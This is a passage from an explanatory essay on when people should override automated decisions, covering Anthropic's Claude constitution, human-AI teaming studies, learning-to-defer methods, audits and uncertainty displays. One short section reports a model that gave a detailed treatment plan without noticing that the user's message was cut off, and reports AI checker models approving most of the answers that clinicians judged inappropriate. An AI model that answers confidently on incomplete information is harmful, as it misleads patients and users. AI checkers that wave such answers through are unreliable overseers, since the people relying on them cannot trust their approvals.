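Homelessness services face the same problem with more at stake. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank people for scarce housing help. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with those of the official scoring systems, or even a negative one, and were worse than those systems at predicting whom caseworkers had helped. The caseworkers may have been wrong, but binding rules based on the models' rankings would impose a view of need that no legislature had chosen.

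People would also need a way to see and challenge the commands. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) cites the copyright takedown notice, which directs a website to remove a specific item, as a micro-directive already in use. Whether the item is a pirated copy or a lawful parody can depend on context that detection software misses, so someone must be able to withdraw even a very specific command. More specific rules reduce the number of exceptions but don't eliminate them. They work best for exceptions that recur, like the lost job, which an office can find by reviewing the exceptions its model has granted.

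### Judgement with a few firm rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and leaves Claude to apply the reasons to each situation. It says that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but that they don't cover every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It therefore limits absolute prohibitions to a short list, which includes helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to follow these prohibitions even when it cannot answer an argument for breaking them.

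The break-even condition supports that division. If a wrong exception could kill thousands of people, L is so large that almost no gain from right exceptions can justify the risk, and people who want mass-casualty weapons will work hard to raise f. Neither concern applies to a torn shirt. An absolute prohibition will still occasionally give the wrong answer, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for reliability.

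It is less clear how well the approach works. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that a model that learns general principles has to work out what those principles require in each setting. The two Claude models they tested were among the strongest of the 12, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to written principles or some other part of Anthropic's methods.

The constitution also doesn't give Claude authority over the refund policy of a business that uses it. It tells Claude to generally follow the business's instructions when they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, and a returns policy clearly does. A shop that wants its agent to take back torn shirts has to grant that power and set its limits. If the agent lacks the power, the constitution asks Claude to at least tell customers what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. That is little use to them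 unless a person at the shop can make the exception.

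## Methods for choosing which cases a person decides

A shop that has someone to make exceptions still has to decide which requests that person sees. Staff who review every request have little time for each one, and they will overrule some correct automated decisions. Researchers have measured how well people and AI perform together, and have designed systems that pass only selected cases to a person.

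### How well people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations.

Where people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging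 when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the break-even condition, in which overrides help only if the official can recognise exceptions.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Most experiments measured average performance, and the researchers accept that a person may be worth keeping to prevent rare, very serious errors.

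Generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. However, the 2024 review had found no significant effect of dividing the work, and the newer experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

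People and AI can also answer separately and pool their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI alone because the two made different mistakes. Pooling takes at least one person's time for every case, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a routine benefit claim.

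### Sending each case to whoever does better

Under deferral, software decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. C. K. Chow studied a simple version in 1970. Chow's rule gives every handover the same penalty, c, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. The software decides a case only if its confidence is at least 1 − c.

Chow's rule does not account for how well the person who receives a case would decide it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising unpigmented melanomas. Chow's rule would send patients with these melanomas to a doctor, which makes things worse if the doctor is even poorer at recognising them. The paper proposes "learning to defer", in which the software also learns where the person does well or badly.

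Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system. The office collects past cases with the recorded facts, the person's decision and the correct answer. It then trains a model to choose among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". Training favours the correct answer in every case, and also favours "defer" where the person was right. The model can therefore concentrate on the cases that people handle badly. In the ideal version, it hands over a case with recorded facts x when

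e_software(x) > e_person(x) + c

where each e is the chance of a mistake in cases with those facts, and c is now only the cost of the person's time.

In an invented example, the rent-supplement office has 1,000 claims of three kinds. Reviewing 100 claims costs as much as three mistakes, so c is 3%.

| Type of claim | Claims | Software's error rate | Caseworkers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steady job | 700 | 2% | 4% |
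| Irregular earnings | 200 | 20% | 25% |
| Shared household | 100 | 15% | 5% |

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every handover. Caseworkers make mistakes in 8.3% of claims on average, and the office adds 3 percentage points for their time, so it sets the cost at 11.3%. The software then hands over claims involving irregular earnings or shared households, because its expected error rate on both exceeds 11.3%. Learned deferral hands over only the shared-household claims, where the caseworkers' error rate is more than 3 points lower than the software's.

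| Method | Claims reviewed | Mistakes | Mistakes plus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| Caseworkers decide everything | 1,000 | 83 | 113 |
| Chow's rule | 300 | 69 | 78 |
| Learned deferral | 100 | 59 | 62 |

Under Chow's rule, caseworkers prevent ten mistakes about shared households but add ten about irregular earnings. The office therefore pays for 300 reviews and ends up with as many mistakes as the software would make alone.

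Real offices rarely know these error rates. Learning to defer needs many past cases with known correct answers, which do not exist for hardship or mercy. Madras and his co-authors had trouble obtaining real decisions, so their experiments used simulated decision-makers. A person's error rate also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire. Each case the software hands over therefore affects how well they handle the next one. Madras and his co-authors also say that if the person is biased against a group, the software should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

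### When a person's knowledge would change the decision

A reviewer may know something useful that does not change the result. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average gain from the decisions the consultation changes.

Suppose wrongly refusing the supplement does five times as much harm as wrongly paying it. The office should then pay whenever the chance that a household needs it is above one in six. For one household, the software estimates a 60% chance, and a phone call would change that to either 40% or 80%, with each equally likely. The office would pay in both cases, so the call wouldn't affect the decision. For another household, the chance is 20%, and a call would change it to 10% or 30%, again with each equally likely. At 30% the office would pay, as it would have without the call, but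 at 10% it should refuse. Paying at 10% has an expected loss of 0.9 wrong payments, while refusing has an expected loss equivalent to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so refusing saves 0.4. This happens half the time, so the call is worth 0.2 wrong payments, or $80 if a wrong payment costs $400.

Shah and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays, using an AI model and five radiologists. They looked at the tenth of cases where each radiologist disagreed most with the AI. When both kinds of error counted equally, they estimated that the radiologist's opinion should have left the decision unchanged in 11% of these cases. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed condition, the estimate was 97%. An office that sends reviewers the cases where they disagree most with the software could therefore have them spend nearly all their time on cases where their opinion should not change the decision.

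### Confident mistakes

All these methods choose cases using only the data the software has. Suppose 500 households had payroll income of $1,600 last month, and five of them have just lost that income. The software refuses all 500 with 99% confidence in each refusal, and that confidence is accurate because only 1% of the refusals are wrong. With c at 3%, the deferral rule would leave all 500 cases to the software, even if caseworkers never made a mistake. The office would have to review 100 households on average to find each exception, although the five households already know they have lost their income.

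Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, describe the problem in terms of categories. The software cannot distinguish cases whose recorded facts are the same. A person may see differences between those cases but miss other differences that the software detects. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it is hard to know when to defer to an expert if only the expert has the relevant information. Their system could learn that caseworkers do better with a certain group of claims, but it could not pick out the one tenant in that group who has lost a job.

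When a decision depends on a fact missing from the system's data, someone who knows that fact has to raise the case. Tenants can appeal, and front-line staff can flag a case for review even if they have no authority to decide it. Flags also help people who would never write an appeal. Dutch call-centre workers could have used them to pass on what parents told them, provided that somebody else had the power to act on it.

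The office should then combine the new fact with the information the software already has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an artificial task in which the answer depends on two facts, one available to the machine and the other to the person. A method that used both facts could solve every case, while even a perfect choice between the machine's answer and the person's could not. A caseworker who learns of a lost job should therefore add it to the file and check the rest of the claim as usual, rather than decide from the phone call alone.

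A language model could ask for a missing fact, but it may not detect that it is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested this by removing the second half of a user's last message. One model produced a detailed plan for treating postpartum depression without mentioning that information might be missing. Having a second model check the answers may not catch such failures. A panel of the study's author and two clinicians judged 23 of 50 sampled answers inappropriate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each approved 16 of those 23.

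### Saving an override for a later case

When overrides are limited, as in the housing model by Pokharel and colleagues, a caseworker also has to decide when to use them. Suppose she has one override left and two cases to decide. An override would gain an average of 10 in half of all cases and nothing in the other half. If she saves it for the second case, her expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should use it in the first case only if the gain there is more than 5.

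A reviewer with one override should save it for a later case more often if most gains are small and a few are very large. Suppose an override is useful in half of cases. In one office, every useful override gains 10. In another, nine in ten gain 1 and the tenth gains 91, so the average is 10 in both. With two cases to come, the threshold for using the override on the first is 5 in both offices. The first office uses it on that case half the time and the second only 5% of the time, when the gain is 91. With three cases to come, the threshold for the first case rises to 7.5 in the first office and 9.3 in the second, because a longer wait gives more chances of a very large gain.

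If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would override just as often. Pokharel and his co-authors prove this for a broad class of distributions. How often she overrides depends on how the gains vary relative to one another, how many overrides she has, and how many cases are still to come.

The policy maximises the total gain but treats some similar households differently. A household with a gain of 4 gets no override if it comes first, but gets one if it comes second and the override is still available. The model also assumes the default rule gives the place to the neediest household, and a caseworker overrides it to help a household that would benefit more. Someone who thinks the neediest should have priority would not consider such an override an improvement.

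The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers relied on their own judgement, not a scoring formula, so the researchers had to infer a rule. They trained a small decision tree to predict placements from 34 household characteristics, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these overrides may simply be the tree's prediction errors.

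Caseworkers were less likely to send someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction when more places in transitional housing had opened up. The odds were 19% lower when 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week. This fits the model, in which an override gives up less when places are free, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people give out more when there is more to give. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Using overrides early in the week makes sense if the gains from them are similar in size, but the pattern could also reflect weekend staffing or a different mix of cases on Mondays. The records do not include how much any household gained from an override, so we cannot tell from them whether caseworkers saved overrides for the households that would gain most.

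### Reasons, logs and random audits

An office needs records to find out whether people's overrides help, whichever cases they decide. A useful log would contain the software's result, the person's decision, the fact that justified any change, the evidence for that fact and what happened later. A supervisor can check a reason such as "Employer's letter confirms job ended on 30 June", but not one as vague as "special circumstances".

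There is little evidence that having to write reasons makes people decide better. Federal judges, for example, explain their sentences and still differ widely. The stronger argument for written reasons is that managers can later group overrides by reason and see which kinds turned out well.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that a system that defers gets human feedback only on the cases it hands over. If the software keeps a kind of claim that it should hand over, the log of human decisions will never reveal the error. An office can look for such errors by sending people a random sample of the claims the software would have kept, without showing them the software's result.

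The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of these claims are exceptions, an audit of 300 will include three on average, and has a 5% chance of including none. Auditors also need to contact the claimants, because an auditor who only rereads the payroll record will miss the same lost job the system missed. Auditors can estimate how common missed exceptions are, but they will find only a few of the people affected, so audits cannot replace appeals and flags.

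### Giving more authority to better reviewers

Since only a minority of the bail judges beat the algorithm, an office might let only staff who override well do so, but identifying them would take a lot of data. If a caseworker was right in 24 of 40 overrides, her success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so she may be doing no better than a coin toss. With 400 overrides and the same success rate, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

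A success rate can also mislead, because a caseworker who overrides only in the most obvious cases will have an excellent record and miss most exceptions. The office therefore also needs audits to estimate how many she missed. She may also judge claims from shared households well but claims with irregular earnings poorly, in which case the office should limit her authority by type of claim. Until it has enough data, the office could ask a second person to approve overrides, as Allegheny County does when screeners want to close a high-risk report.

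### Turning repeated overrides into rules

If the log shows many overrides for the same reason and the office has checked that they were right, it can change the rule, as Alibaba did with its packing instructions.

Improving the rule also changes the value of the remaining overrides. In the earlier break-even example, where 5% of claims were exceptions, a right override had to gain 2.375 times what a wrong one lost. Suppose the office adds a question about lost jobs to the form and the share of exceptions falls to 2%. If caseworkers keep overriding at the same rates, the ratio rises to about 6.1. The office may then need to restrict overrides that were worthwhile under the old rule.

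Designers can also adapt software to the cases that people leave to it. Greenwood and her co-authors describe a flight-booking agent that customers use for holidays but never for business trips. Its designers could stop training it on business trips and improve it for holidays. Customers might then use it differently, which would require another round of changes. In simulations, this process did not always find the best design, but the result often performed quite well.

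### Showing uncertainty

Software can also show a person how uncertain its prediction is and leave the decision to them. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction from the decision-maker with showing it alongside a yellow warning flag. Withholding it assumes that people do better without it, but a loan officer may have no more information than the model about whether an applicant will repay.

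Lenders often have incomplete records for people from groups that banks have historically refused, so predictions about them tend to be more uncertain. If the software withholds those predictions, these applicants face slower manual reviews more often than others with similar finances. Sargeant and her co-authors conclude that flagging uncertain predictions is less likely to break British discrimination law than withholding them, though they are unsure whether flags improve decisions.

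People may also misread a missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding potentially harmful AI predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians left more conditions untreated. According to a summary in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An office that hands a case to a person should therefore say why, for example that the earnings records conflict.

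The 2026 admissions experiment *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* shows how much uncertainty a plain score can hide. Officers saw one score from 1 to 10 and no sign that a second, similar model often disagreed. For about a fifth of applicants, the two scores were at least three points apart. Showing officers the higher score had no clear effect on admission (an estimated 0.42 percentage points), and the data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But when officers saw the lower score, they admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an increase of even one percentage point would have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter.

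The experiment did not test whether officers would have decided better if they had known that the models' scores differed. A university could show officers both scores, or ask a second officer to read the applications on which the scores differ most. Neither step would reveal information missing from both models. The two models used the same kinds of information, which did not include recommendation letters, so they could give similar scores to an applicant whose letter would have changed an officer's mind.
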